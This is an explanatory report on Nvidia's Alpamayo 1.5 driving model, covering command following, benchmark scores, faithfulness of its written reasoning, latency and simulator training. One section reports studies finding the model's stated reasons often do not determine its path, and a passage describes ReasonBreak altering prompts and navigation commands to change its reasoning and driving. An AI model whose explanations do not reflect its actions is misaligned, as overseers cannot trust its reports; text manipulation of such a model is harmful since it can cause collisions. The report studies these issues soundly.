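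Alpamayo 1.5 could help train a smaller model by adding examples of both turns to a recording that contains only the drive straight ahead. Its traces could also show whether its reasoning includes the oncoming car, which matters for a left turn but not a right turn. However, if Alpamayo 1.5 drives straight when the command is "turn left", the smaller model will learn from that example to ignore commands.

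Flow matching uses random noise, so developers comparing the runs need to keep the random numbers fixed or compare many paths for each command. There is no recorded left turn to measure against, so they can't use minADE and need a map or another way to check which exit the path takes.

A simulator can show what happens after the first few seconds, but reconstructed scenes are poorly suited to turns the original car never made. If the recorded car went straight and the simulated car turns left with a radius of 15 metres, after about 11 metres it will be 4 metres from the recorded path, which was the cut-off in Nvidia's 2025 tests. At 5 metres per second, that takes just over two seconds. Beyond that point, the simulator has to draw a side street that the original cameras may barely have seen. Lane or speed changes keep the car closer to the recorded path.

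### Tests of whether the models follow commands

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 itself in reconstructed scenes. Each scene was run twice from the same starting point, with two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions, and a model passed the pair only if it carried out both. This is a good way to tell whether a model follows instructions or drives the same way regardless. A car that always turns left completes half of a set of left-or-straight instructions but passes no pairs.

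In these scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100% for avoiding collisions and staying on the road and 97.17 out of 100 for progress along a reference path, but zero for paired instructions. The tasks in the reconstructed scenes covered choosing a lane and keeping to a speed over a marked stretch, so they included the kind of limit that Nvidia's promise of "constraints" suggests.

Despite the zero, the model could have completed one instruction in many of the pairs. You and colleagues also set strict rules. For a speed request, the car has to drive the whole marked stretch and comply throughout, so a model that slowed down but not quite enough would fail. The zero also doesn't show how the model handles ordinary turns at junctions, for which Nvidia presumably gave it the most training. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of a model whose behaviour a developer can set by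 typing.

Other models had the same weakness. In the benchmark's main tests in CARLA, a simulator with computer-drawn streets, for 93.2% of successful runs the model did not also succeed when given the opposite instruction. No model in these tests completed both instructions of a pair in all three wordings the researchers tried.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested four driving models at real junctions, including Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super. They first recorded drives in which a computer picked a legal direction at random before each junction and read it out to the driver. The recordings cover 321 approaches to 117 junctions. They then froze each recording 15, 5 and 0 metres before the stop line and gave the models the legal commands the driver had not received. Because the junctions had two or three legal directions, this produced up to 466 alternative commands at each distance.

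They measured how much more often a model made the requested manoeuvre with the command than without it. For Alpamayo 2 Super, after further training on drives with Google Maps instructions, commands raised the share of requested manoeuvres it made by 31 percentage points at 15 metres and 18 at 5 metres. The gain may be smaller at 5 metres because the car has often begun to slow down or turn for the original manoeuvre by then, so its past motion conflicts with the new command.

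For the same paper, the researchers also recorded drives in which a passenger gave the directions. Further training brought the models' predicted paths 23 to 59% closer to the recorded ones, but removing the passenger's instructions had no consistent effect on the error. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the models adapting to the car, the camera and the city. All four models used only one front camera, which put Alpamayo 1.5 at a disadvantage because Nvidia mainly trained it with four cameras.

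The wording of commands may matter too. For the same 87 manoeuvres, Google Maps named the road in 93% of cases and gave a distance in 34%. The passenger almost never named a road and never gave a distance, but used words such as "here" or "now" for 44% of the manoeuvres. A model trained on "turn left in 200m" must handle quite different language when a person says "right here", though this comparison involved only one passenger. Qwen-Drive, another of the four models, followed alternative commands more reliably when given a fixed code for the manoeuvre than when given a sentence.

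*doPlan* (2026), which introduces a dataset of passenger instructions, tested stronger guidance on the newer Alpamayo 2 model. The tests included 851 instructions for a single left or right turn. A test counted as a success only if the path moved to the correct side for both the original instruction and its reverse. Stronger guidance changed the paths more, but there was little evidence that it reliably moved them in the requested direction. This fits the formula for guidance, which suggests that a larger response is useful only if the model's original response points the right way.

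Most of the turns in *doPlan* began after the end of the predicted path, as with the junction 200 metres away. This makes the weak response less surprising, but the result was much the same for turns within the path. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested the model close to the stop line and after further training, which may explain their better result. The two studies suggest that the newer model can respond to a plain command just before a junction, but that developers can't rely on it to follow everyday passenger language.

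Nvidia has not published a figure for how often Alpamayo 1.5 carries out a command. The scores in its model card and on its August reference page cover distance from the human path, answers to questions, reasoning and driving in simulation. The marketing page from May describes the model's paths as "compliant" but gives no figure.

Such a figure would not be hard to define. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), a paper on another driving model, reports the share of each type of instruction that passes a check, and the difference between the car's final speed and the requested speed. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most informative version would test commands that differ from what the human driver did, and would report results for turns, lane changes and speed limits separately.

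Researchers are also working on training methods that make models follow instructions better. Wu and colleagues found that adding the alternative directions at each junction to the training data improved several types of planner. *Cartender* describes a way to do this with ordinary recordings. A vision-language model proposes other manoeuvres with matching instructions, and marks instructions that the scene rules out. *Vega* (2026) trains a model on driving scenes with written instructions and has it generate images of the future that fit both the instruction and the planned actions. Developers could try some of these methods on Alpamayo 1.5, since they can train its weights further.

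### When a command conflicts with the road

Sometimes a model should not follow an instruction, such as when it is told to turn left but the street is closed or someone is crossing it. You et al. include such cases in their definition of good instruction following, and expect a safe response when a request is unsafe or impossible.

Recorded drives contain few examples of a command that the model should refuse, because the route instruction normally describes a turn that the driver was able to make. The reinforcement learning described in the 2025 paper doesn't teach the model when to refuse either, because its consistency reward compares the path with the reasoning trace, not with the command. If the command is "turn left", and the model writes that it will go straight and then does so, it earns the full consistency reward whether the street on the left was closed or open. Nvidia may have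 changed the rewards for Alpamayo 1.5, but it has not documented how the model handles a conflict between a command and the scene.

A model that ignores all commands would do very well on a test with only impossible commands, because it would never turn into the closed street. Testers also need to check that the same model turns left when the street is open.

A text prompt only makes some paths more likely than others. If a developer types "stay below 30 km/h", the model may slow down in most scenes but speed up in one that resembles a fast road in its training data. A fixed limit in a separate program doesn't depend on how the model responds to the prompt.

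Speed is an easy case. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, the limit is 8.33 (30 km/h), and the planned path has the car accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. After four time steps, the car would be over the limit at 8.4 metres per second. A short program can calculate this from the planned accelerations and reduce them before the car moves. The program then has to check the new path for collisions, because the car will reach every later point at a different time.

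Other limits are harder to enforce this way. To stop the car from crossing a solid line, the program needs its own perception system to detect the line, and that system has weaknesses too. A strict rule can also be wrong, for example when crossing the line is the only way to avoid a child. Nvidia's plans for cars include separate safety software, the Halos system, which it describes in the press release as providing "guardrails" for AI models that reason.

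Developers could also combine the two approaches by generating many paths from Alpamayo 1.5 and discarding those that break a limit or take the wrong exit. They would need their own way to choose among the rest, because the released version gives no score for ranking its paths, according to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026). That paper tested the model with commands such as "Turn left" and "Go straight", and used the first path in its accuracy tests. If no path passes the check, the car needs a fallback that doesn't come from the model, such as slowing to a stop.

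## How Alpamayo 1.5 scored in Nvidia's tests and in outside tests

When Nvidia announced Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026, it claimed "state-of-the-art performance in multiple aspects" but gave no figures. It has since published two different sets of scores. The model card lists a minADE of 1.11 metres and an AlpaSim score of 0.81 (kilometres between failures). In August, Nvidia reported a minADE of 0.916 metres and an AlpaSim score of 1.37 for the same model. Most of the difference probably comes from the tests, because Nvidia changed them and did not announce new weights.

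### Two sets of scores from Nvidia

| Measure and document | Test set | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE, model cards | 937 samples | 1.22 m | 1.11 m |
| minADE, August 2026 | 1,434 samples | Not given | 0.916 m |
| AlpaSim score, model cards | 910 scenes | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.01 |
| AlpaSim score, August 2026 | 913 scenes | Not given | 1.37 ± 0.10 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. The older model's scores come from Nvidia's *Alpamayo R1 10B*, a copy of that model's card. On the same samples and scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 improved modestly on Alpamayo 1, with a 9% lower minADE and 11% more distance driven between failures.

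Nvidia's reference page makes the gains look much larger because it lists the August scores of Alpamayo 1.5 beside the old scores of Alpamayo 1. Comparing them gives a 25% lower minADE and an 88% higher AlpaSim score. The page cites the card of the later Alpamayo 2 Super for the sizes of the test sets, 1,434 samples and 913 scenes. It attributes the numbers 937 and 910 to a "third-party write-up", but both are in Nvidia's own cards and on another Nvidia website. The table in the August blog post avoids the mix-up by comparing Alpamayo 1.5 only with the newer model, on the same test sets.

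The new samples alone could explain the better minADE. Suppose the 1,434 samples include all 937 old ones. The average error on the 497 added samples would then be:

(1,434 × 0.916 − 937 × 1.11) / 497 ≈ 0.55 m

This is half the old average, so the added samples would have to be much easier, although Nvidia calls both sets "challenging". Nvidia may instead have picked an entirely new set. In the model card, Nvidia doesn't list the 937 samples or explain how it chose them, so outside teams can't repeat the test. A user on the model's Hugging Face page asked what the samples were.

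Three extra scenes can't explain the jump in the AlpaSim score from 0.81 to 1.37. The 910 scenes last 20 seconds each, or about five hours altogether. At an average of 30 km/h, the model would cover about 150 kilometres. A score of 0.81 would then mean 185 failures, and a score of 1.37 would mean 109, which is 76 fewer.

A change in which failures count is a more likely cause. In Nvidia's 2025 paper, leaving out close encounters from behind raised the reasoning model's score from 0.50 to 0.87, a factor of 1.7, which is the same factor as the rise from 0.81 to 1.37. This is only circumstantial evidence, because neither the card nor the August post defines the failures precisely. Better images may also have helped, since Nvidia announced a new version of its rendering software in March. The 913 scenes are public, and Kim and colleagues identify them as a release of AlpaSim scenes labelled "public_2601".

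The error bars also grew, from 0.01 to 0.10. With 185 failures, the count would vary by about 14 between similar sets of scenes just by chance. That is 7%, or 0.06 on a score of 0.81. An error bar of 0.01 is too small to include this variation, so it probably describes repeated runs on the same scenes. A developer could use it to judge how closely a second run should match the first, but not to predict how the model would do on other streets.

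The copy of the card in Nvidia's software catalogue, updated in July 2026, still lists gains that the 2025 paper reported for small models, not for Alpamayo 1.5. In a note beside them, an editor asks for 10B figures and ends with "Reminder not to publish." The version label in the catalogue contains "fp8", which suggests that the download stores at least part of the model in 8-bit numbers to save memory. The card doesn't specify whether its scores apply to that version.

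### Answers to questions about a driving scene

LingoQA tests whether a model can answer questions about short driving videos. A separate trained model, Lingo-Judge, grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 74.2. Nvidia's August table gives these scores for general-purpose models:

| Model | LingoQA score |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 72.2 |
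| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 |

Alpamayo 1.5 narrowly beat a general model with about three times as many parameters. But its training data included LingoQA, which gave it practice with this kind of question and the expected style of answer, an advantage the general models may not have had. The general models were also old by August 2026, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025.

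The Qwen2.5-VL row in the August table may be mislabelled. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the same score, 62.2, for the 7-billion-parameter version, which is a tenth of the size listed in the table. The two versions could have tied, but it is at least as likely that Nvidia listed the wrong size in one of the documents.

### Explanations of unusual scenes

Nvidia's own reasoning benchmark is harder and covers rare events, such as emergency scenes, roadworks and junctions crowded with pedestrians. The model receives a clip from several cameras and has to write an open-ended answer explaining which road users matter, why the situation is difficult and what the car should do. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.502.

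According to Nvidia's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), a model called AlpaJudge compares each explanation with a hidden reference and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the two agree. Contestants can submit up to six explanations for each event, but only the first counts for the ranking. The final score is the average over all events.

The score of 0.414 is an average grade, so it doesn't mean that 41% of the explanations were right. A model that explained one event well (0.9) and another badly (0.1) would have the same average as a model that left the judge undecided on both (0.5 each).

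GPT-5.5 outscored Alpamayo 1.5 even though Alpamayo 1.5 learned from 3 million driving explanations in the benchmark's own format. This casts some doubt on the idea that a driving model needs special training to reason about rare events. However, the size of the lead is hard to interpret because the August table doesn't specify which images or prompt GPT-5.5 received. The benchmark also grades only text, so a model could explain every scene perfectly and still plan bad paths.

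Newer leaderboard entries aren't strictly comparable with the August scores. On 6 October, Nvidia removed 24 events because another of its datasets contained human explanations for the same clips. That left 260 events in 199 clips. If the August test used all 284 events, the removal could lower Alpamayo 1.5's score to 0.36 if its grades on the removed events were all perfect, or raise it to 0.45 if they were all zero. A typical mix of grades would barely change the score.

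The competition built on this benchmark closed on 31 October. Nvidia planned to send participants the final results in mid-November and to announce the winners in early December.

### The driving competition and its scoring rules

A second public competition tests driving in AlpaSim. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says the competition aims to measure how long models can drive without an at-fault incident. *Argus* (2026), a paper on another driving model, describes the competition's two tracks. One uses scenes of about 20 seconds from Nvidia's recordings, and the other scenes of about 5.5 seconds from nuPlan, an older public dataset. In both, the other road users move as they did in the recordings.

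The competition doesn't use kilometres between failures. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), a report from a contestant in the nuPlan track, gives the rule for a single scene:

score = 0 after an at-fault collision, an exit from the road, or an exit from a corridor 4 metres to either side of the human path

score = min(progress / 0.8, 1) otherwise

The score compares the car's progress with the human driver's. A car that covers 60% of the human's distance without an incident scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and one that covers 80% or more gets full marks, so a slightly more cautious driver isn't penalized. But a car that safely takes a different street scores zero because it has left the corridor.

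The official ranking for Nvidia's own scenes uses yet another number, the Policy Capability Score. Gao and colleagues, who entered that track, describe it as an estimate from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ passes a scene of difficulty b with this probability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

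A model with ability 1 passes a scene of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a scene of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. The organisers can estimate both ability and difficulty from which models pass which scenes. Passing a scene that most models fail is stronger evidence of a model's ability than passing one that almost every model passes.

The software behind the competition changed several times. Nvidia's competition page lists an early version that recorded violations in some scenes even when the car followed the human path exactly. Another version didn't check whether the car left the road in the nuPlan track. After the October correction, the organisers kept the old standings available beside the new ones.

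Entries closed on 31 October for the track using Nvidia's scenes and on 16 November for the nuPlan track. At least the top three teams in each track were then to get extra runs, because the result of a single run depends partly on luck. The organisers aimed to choose the winners by 15 and 23 November respectively and to present the results at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

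### Outside runs of Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim

Outside teams have also run Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model built on Alibaba's Qwen, reports rerunning both Alpamayo models under the same conditions as the new model. The table compares Alpamayo 1.5 with the version of Qwen-Drive trained by reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | Qwen-Drive |
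|---|---|---|
| Close encounters, all | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Close encounters, at fault only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| AlpaSim score, counting all events | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| AlpaSim score, counting at-fault events | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The same model in the same test scores 0.23 or 0.45, depending on how blame is assigned. Both scores are far below Nvidia's 0.81 and 1.37. The scenes and settings may differ, so the gap doesn't mean that either team made a mistake, but AlpaSim scores should not be compared across papers.

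The score also increases with distance driven, so a model can have fewer failures and still score lower. Qwen-Drive left the road in 12.0% of runs, less often than either Alpamayo model, and had as many at-fault close encounters as Alpamayo 1.5, but it scored lower. If these were the only failures counted, Alpamayo 1.5 must have driven at least a fifth farther per scene than Qwen-Drive. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* warns against reading an AlpaSim score in isolation.

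Two other outside results use the competition's scale from 0 to 1. One is in *alpamayo distillation*, a page about a smaller version of the model. In a run on 32 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had an average scene score of 0.706, passed 24 scenes and caused a collision in 3. The 0.706 is a share of the possible points, so it can't be compared with Nvidia's 0.81, which is a number of kilometres.

Thirty-two scenes are also too few to compare models with similar pass rates. If a model's true pass rate is 75%, its measured rate would often land anywhere between 60% and 90% by chance. *SIMFORGE D1.5* used a larger set of 94 scenes and found similar overall results for Alpamayo 1.5, the smaller version, and a faster way of running the original. Its developers declined to rank the three because each had only one run per scene.

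Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes fails because it follows the wrong one of the paths it generates. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) had the model generate eight candidate paths and used a separate program, trained on recorded drives, to estimate which was best. The test covered 100 AlpaSim scenes, with three runs for each setting. Choosing a path this way raised the average score by 0.032 with four cameras and by 0.052 with one. The car left the road less often but collided slightly more often. This mixed result may be because the program learned to judge paths from recordings, where a path that makes good progress looks good even if it would end in a collision a few seconds later.

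### Smaller models that drove better

In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI released a driving model with 68 million parameters, about 1/160 as many as Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the model scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. Training took less than a day on one computer with eight Nvidia H100 processors.

The model does not generate written reasoning. It receives two front-camera images taken a second apart and the car's current speed. It can also receive three target points on the planned route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Like Alpamayo's action expert, it generates a path by flow matching. KE:SAI trained it on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, mostly from Nvidia's open dataset, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.5.

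KE:SAI attributes much of the result to the order of training, which is designed to prevent two shortcuts. A network that is given the car's speed can predict most recordings well by keeping that speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A network that is given target points can steer towards them even when one lies off the road.

The researchers therefore first taught the network to recognise its surroundings without the speed or the target points. They then added the speed and trained the network to drive, and introduced the target points only at the end. Even then, they removed each of the three points with a probability of 91%. All three were missing in about 75% (0.91³) of the training examples, so the network had to keep using the images.

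The target points could make the comparison with Alpamayo unequal. According to *Argus*, AlpaSim builds its route by projecting the recorded drive onto the lane centres, so points on that route show which way the human driver went and roughly where the lane is. Alpamayo 1.5 receives its route only as text, which is much less precise than coordinates, and Alpamayo 1 receives no route. KE:SAI's data also included about 7 hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped the model handle the simulator's style of scene.

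KE:SAI also co-organises the AlpaSim competition, so it knows the simulator well, but its teams can't win prizes. It published the code, the weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, which makes its result easier to check than Nvidia's. Contestants objected that the release came so close to the deadline, and the organisers gave the nuPlan track two more weeks.

Nvidia has a similar result of its own. OmniDreams is an Nvidia model that generates simulated camera video, and researchers turned a version with about 2 billion parameters into a driving model. It plans a path without writing a reason first. In 574 AlpaSim scenes, Nvidia measured these collision rates:

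| Collision | Alpamayo 1.5 | OmniDreams driving model |
|---|---|---|
| From the front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| From the side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| From behind | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| All | 6.9% | 4.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in collisions from behind, which fell from about 30 scenes to 17. Front and side collisions together fell from about nine scenes to seven or eight, too small a change to show a difference. As in Nvidia's 2025 tests, the drop in collisions from behind may only mean that the model kept closer to the human driver's pace and so stayed ahead of replayed cars that couldn't brake. In a related test on 501 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 did worst with a single camera.

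Both results show that a model can do well in AlpaSim without 10 billion parameters or a written explanation. The models also differ in their data, training and inputs, so the explanation may still be useful. A fair test would run the same model with and without the explanation, as Nvidia did with its small models in 2025.

The scenes may also require little reasoning. A model can pass most of them by staying in its lane and keeping a safe distance for 20 seconds. A model that can't interpret a police officer's hand signals loses points only in the few scenes that include them. Alpamayo 1.5 could still drive better in those scenes, but an average over 900 scenes wouldn't show it.

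Alpamayo 1.5 can label recordings and answer questions, which the KE:SAI model can't do. But a carmaker that only wants good example paths for training a small model has less reason to choose Alpamayo 1.5 than its size suggests.

### Whether the stated reason causes the path

Alpamayo's written reasons can match its path without influencing it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes "behavioral" from "mechanistic" faithfulness. Researchers can judge behavioral faithfulness by comparing texts with actions. They have to change the text and see whether the action changes with it to establish mechanistic faithfulness.

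That paper's strictest behavioural standard requires the images to determine the text and the text to determine the action. Alpamayo can't meet it because its action expert also uses the images directly, so the open question is how much of the path depends on the text. Three studies from 2026 changed Alpamayo 1.5's text, and their results differ.

*VLADriveBench* ran Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator and inserted sentences about braking or accelerating into the model's reasoning. Text about braking shortened the planned path by about one standard deviation on average (an effect size of about −1.0), and text about accelerating lengthened it. When a hazard wasn't prominent enough in the images, false text could lead to a crash.

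*VLADriveBench* used images from the CARLA simulator, citing licensing restrictions. These images don't look like the real streets in Alpamayo's training data. A model that gets little from unfamiliar images may rely more on the text, so the researchers treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They expect the direction of the effect to hold on real images, and they asked Nvidia and others with suitable data to repeat the test.

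*CausalDriveBench* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion using recordings of real streets. When the researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 a rationale that contradicted the correct behaviour, its path hardly changed. They call the reasoning "functionally decorative".

This test had unfamiliar inputs too. The images came from four moments half a second apart, whereas Nvidia trained and tested the model mainly with images a tenth of a second apart. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 5 metres between images instead of 1. A rear camera also replaced the telephoto camera. These changes could have weakened the link between text and path, but poor images might equally make the model rely more on text, as *VLADriveBench* assumes.

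*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested four driving models by editing their reasoning. The edits included negating the stated decision, swapping it and inserting a mistake. The researchers counted how often the path followed the direction in the text:

| Model | Scenes in which the path followed the text | Share |
|---|---|---|
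| Alpamayo 1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 93% |

This test found a close link between text and path in AutoVLA, a driving model from another group, so such a link is possible and the test can detect it. Alpamayo 1.5's text was a poor guide to its path in more than half of the scenes.

These numbers are too close to rank the two Alpamayo models. That conflicts with *VLADriveBench*, where the text's effect was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. *VLADriveBench* suggests reinforcement learning as the reason, since Nvidia used it to reward agreement between text and path. Nvidia also changed the backbone and the training data, so neither study can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, although the later study describes it as the only difference between the two models.

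Another difference is that *VLADriveBench* measured the length of the path, which mostly depends on speed, while the later study measured its direction. The text may well affect the car's speed more than its direction, because on a straight road the images are consistent with many speeds but only one sensible direction. Nobody has yet tested the text's effect on both speed and direction in the same real scenes, with the four cameras and the timing that Nvidia used.

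Nvidia's August post describes the traces more favourably, as "insights into why a driving decision was made", and suggests using them to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This works only if the reasoning influences the action. If a trace gives a pedestrian as the reason for a path that would have been the same without that sentence, an engineer might correct the model's explanations without changing its driving.

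*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the model's reasoning matches its trajectory while the car drives. Its researchers labelled 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory that Alpamayo 1.5 had produced in AlpaSim. Like the consistency reward in Nvidia's 2025 paper, the monitor checks only whether the two agree, so it would miss a wrong explanation that fits the path.

### Altered commands and camera images

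Even if the model's own reasoning has a limited effect on the path, text from outside can still disturb it. *ReasonBreak* (2026) made realistic changes to the main prompt and navigation commands that Alpamayo 1.5 receives. For both kinds of text, some changes altered the reasoning and some altered the path. The navigation commands that make the model steerable are therefore also another way for errors and attacks to affect its output.

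This is consistent with the model's poor results on following commands, because a command can change a path without moving it in the requested direction. Developers would need to test both how well the model follows a command and how much its driving changes when the same command is reworded.

*ReasonBreak* reports the effect on collisions and near misses only for the changes that succeeded. Those figures show how bad a successful attack can be, but would overstate the average effect of a typing error or an odd street name.

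Fog and other conditions can also degrade camera images. *Lost in Fog* (2026) notes that earlier work on bad weather mostly tested whether a system still recognises objects. In a model that writes out its reasoning, an error in recognising objects can also affect that reasoning. If fog hides a cyclist, the text may leave the cyclist out, and the action expert then receives neither a clear image nor a written warning. Reasoning could also help, if the model writes that visibility is poor and slows down. The paper's title describes the reasoning of such models as fragile under these conditions.

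*Lost in Fog* also describes the 12% planning gain in Nvidia's 2025 paper as a closed-loop result, but Nvidia measured the gain on recordings, with one of its small models.

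## Training in simulation, larger successors and versions small enough for a car

The released Alpamayo 1.5 takes about 0.7 seconds to make a single decision on one of Nvidia's fastest workstation graphics cards. A car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time. Nvidia offers the model as a teacher, which developers run in a data centre to help train a smaller model for the car. Nvidia's reference page lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" as a common error.

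### The 99 milliseconds in the 2025 paper

*Alpamayo-R1* seems to contradict this, because its abstract reports road tests and a latency of 99 milliseconds, just inside the 100 milliseconds that the paper gives as the usual limit for real-time driving. Nvidia measured that time on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation card. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed the released Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of card and got a very different result:

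| Stage | 2025 paper | Released Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3 ms | 87 ms |
| Processing the whole input | 17 ms | 165 ms |
| Writing the reasoning trace | 70 ms (40 tokens) | 272 ms (about 16 tokens) |
| Generating the path | 9 ms (5 steps) | 193 ms (8 steps) |
| Total | 99 ms | 717 ms |

Some of the gap comes from software. When Li and colleagues compiled the same model more efficiently, the total fell to 513 milliseconds. The released model also uses four cameras, while most of the paper's experiments used two.

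The writing speed suggests that the main difference is model size. To write one token, the card normally has to read all of the language model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, 8.2 billion parameters take up 16.4 gigabytes. The card reads about 1.8 terabytes per second, so each token should take at least 9 milliseconds. In the 2025 test, each token took 1.75 milliseconds. Storing the weights in fewer bits or checking several guessed tokens at once can bring the time below 9 milliseconds, but the simplest explanation is that Nvidia timed a much smaller model. The paper doesn't state the size of the model it timed, and many of its other experiments used models with 0.5 billion parameters.

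In the road test, a car drove through city traffic without human intervention. In the example Nvidia shows, it slows for a red light, waits, and turns when the light changes. The test is evidence that a model of this design can drive a real car for some distance, but it doesn't show whether the 10-billion-parameter model can run on a production vehicle's hardware either. The paper doesn't identify the model in the car as that one, and a test car can carry a workstation card that would be too expensive and use too much power for a production vehicle.

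On smaller computers, the released models are slower still. Li and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. It took 3.8 seconds to generate one path and 14.6 seconds to generate six. At 50 km/h, a car covers 52 metres in 3.8 seconds. Jeon and colleagues measured about 4 seconds per path for Alpamayo 1 on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer, and called this impractical for real-time use. They add that a slow model could still be useful in a car alongside a light, fast one, an arrangement some other driving systems use.

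### Speeding up the 10B model

Li and colleagues got the time on the workstation card down to 151 milliseconds by removing repeated or unnecessary work from every stage:

- The model looks at four frames from each camera, and it has already processed three of them at the previous step. The faster version keeps the stored results and processes only the new frame.
- A small draft model guesses up to eight words or word pieces of the reasoning trace, and the backbone checks them together. On average it accepts 5.6, because the traces follow a predictable pattern.
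- In the middle of flow matching, the predicted direction barely changes. The software reuses an earlier prediction in four of the eight steps.
- The backbone's weights take up 4 bits each instead of 16.

The researchers call the loss of accuracy negligible. The minADE rose 10%, from 0.767 to 0.844 metres, but the error of a single path fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. In 100 AlpaSim scenes, collisions fell from 19 to 15 and road departures from 41 to 32, while driving in the wrong lane rose from 45 to 51. With so few scenes, all three changes could be due to chance.

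On Jetson Thor, the faster version still took 944 milliseconds. It makes simulation and labelling cheaper, but a car needs something smaller.

### The teacher's work

Speed matters much less for a teacher. Producing one path and one reasoning trace for every second of Nvidia's 1,701 hours of public recordings would require 6.1 million decisions. At 717 milliseconds each, one card would need 51 days, and fifty cards would need about one day.

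The student model then goes into the car, where Nvidia intends it to run on the DRIVE AGX Thor computer. Thor has 64 gigabytes of memory, shared by all the software it runs. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out that this makes commercial sense for Nvidia, which gives away the model and sells the chips that developers tune the smaller versions for.

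Developers still have to do much of this work themselves. When Nvidia published its guide to training Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation, it was still only planning a script for distilling the model to fit on one graphics processor. Outside developers have since made a smaller version, which did about as well as the original in a test on 94 AlpaSim scenes.

### AlpaGym

A student model can inherit its teacher's driving errors, so developers may want to correct the teacher first. Nvidia announced a tool for this, AlpaGym, at its GTC conference in Taipei on 1 June 2026, and planned to release the code by mid-June.

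The reinforcement learning in the 2025 paper scored paths that the model had planned from recordings. The car never followed those paths, so the model had no chance to learn from a small error that grew over the next ten seconds. AlpaGym has the model drive whole scenes in AlpaSim and scores the result. Nvidia describes a loop with these steps:

1. The current model drives a scene in AlpaSim, where each of its decisions changes what the cameras show next.
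2. AlpaSim records the outcome, including progress, collisions and departures from the road.
3. A reward function turns the record into a score.
4. GRPO, the method from the 2025 paper, compares the scores and makes the behaviour in the better drives more probable.
5. The updated model drives again.

Nvidia suggests starting with a simple reward:

r = progress − 10 · collision − 5 · off-road − 0.01 · distance from the human path

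Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, distance is in metres, and the model drives the same scene four times. In the first drive, it finishes without an incident, averages 1 metre from the human path, and earns a reward of 0.99. In the second, it drives slowly, covers 60% of the route, falls an average of 8 metres behind, and earns 0.52. In the third, it leaves the road halfway, averages 3 metres from the human path, and earns −4.53. In the fourth, it crashes after 90% of the route, averages 2 metres from the human path, and earns −9.12.

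The average reward is about −3.04. The fast clean drive is 4.03 above it and the slow one 3.56, so training encourages both almost equally. In a scene like this, the model mainly learns not to crash. Progress determines which drive it should copy only when all four are free of incidents. A car that never moves also avoids both large penalties, so developers need to check that training hasn't made the model too cautious. Nvidia recommends adding more reward terms once videos of the drives show which mistakes remain.

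AlpaGym runs the driving and the training at the same time to keep the processors busy. Some drives therefore come from slightly outdated weights, so their scores reflect an earlier version of the model. Nvidia lists this lag as something to monitor.

AlpaGym also comes with a traffic model that lets other cars respond to the simulated one. This matters more in training than in testing, because with replayed traffic the driving model could learn not to brake even when it has a reason to.

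Nvidia describes AlpaGym as scaling from one graphics processor to a cluster, but the 10B model needs at least two. The full set of scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes. As of August, Alpamayo 1.5 was the only Alpamayo model AlpaGym supported, though developers could connect their own models.

### Evidence that training in the simulator helps

Nvidia's guide doesn't report how much better Alpamayo 1.5 drives after training in AlpaGym. Its example is a short run to check that the parts work together, followed by a drive through a single scene. Nvidia leaves developers to compare versions on scenes kept out of training.

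Outside researchers have measured the effect of similar training on openpilot, a much smaller driver-assistance model. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models can complete ordinary turns at junctions. Openpilot, which was built for lane keeping, initially passed 19% of the turns in AlpaSim. Training on recordings raised this to 51%, and training on the model's own driving in AlpaSim raised it to 76%.

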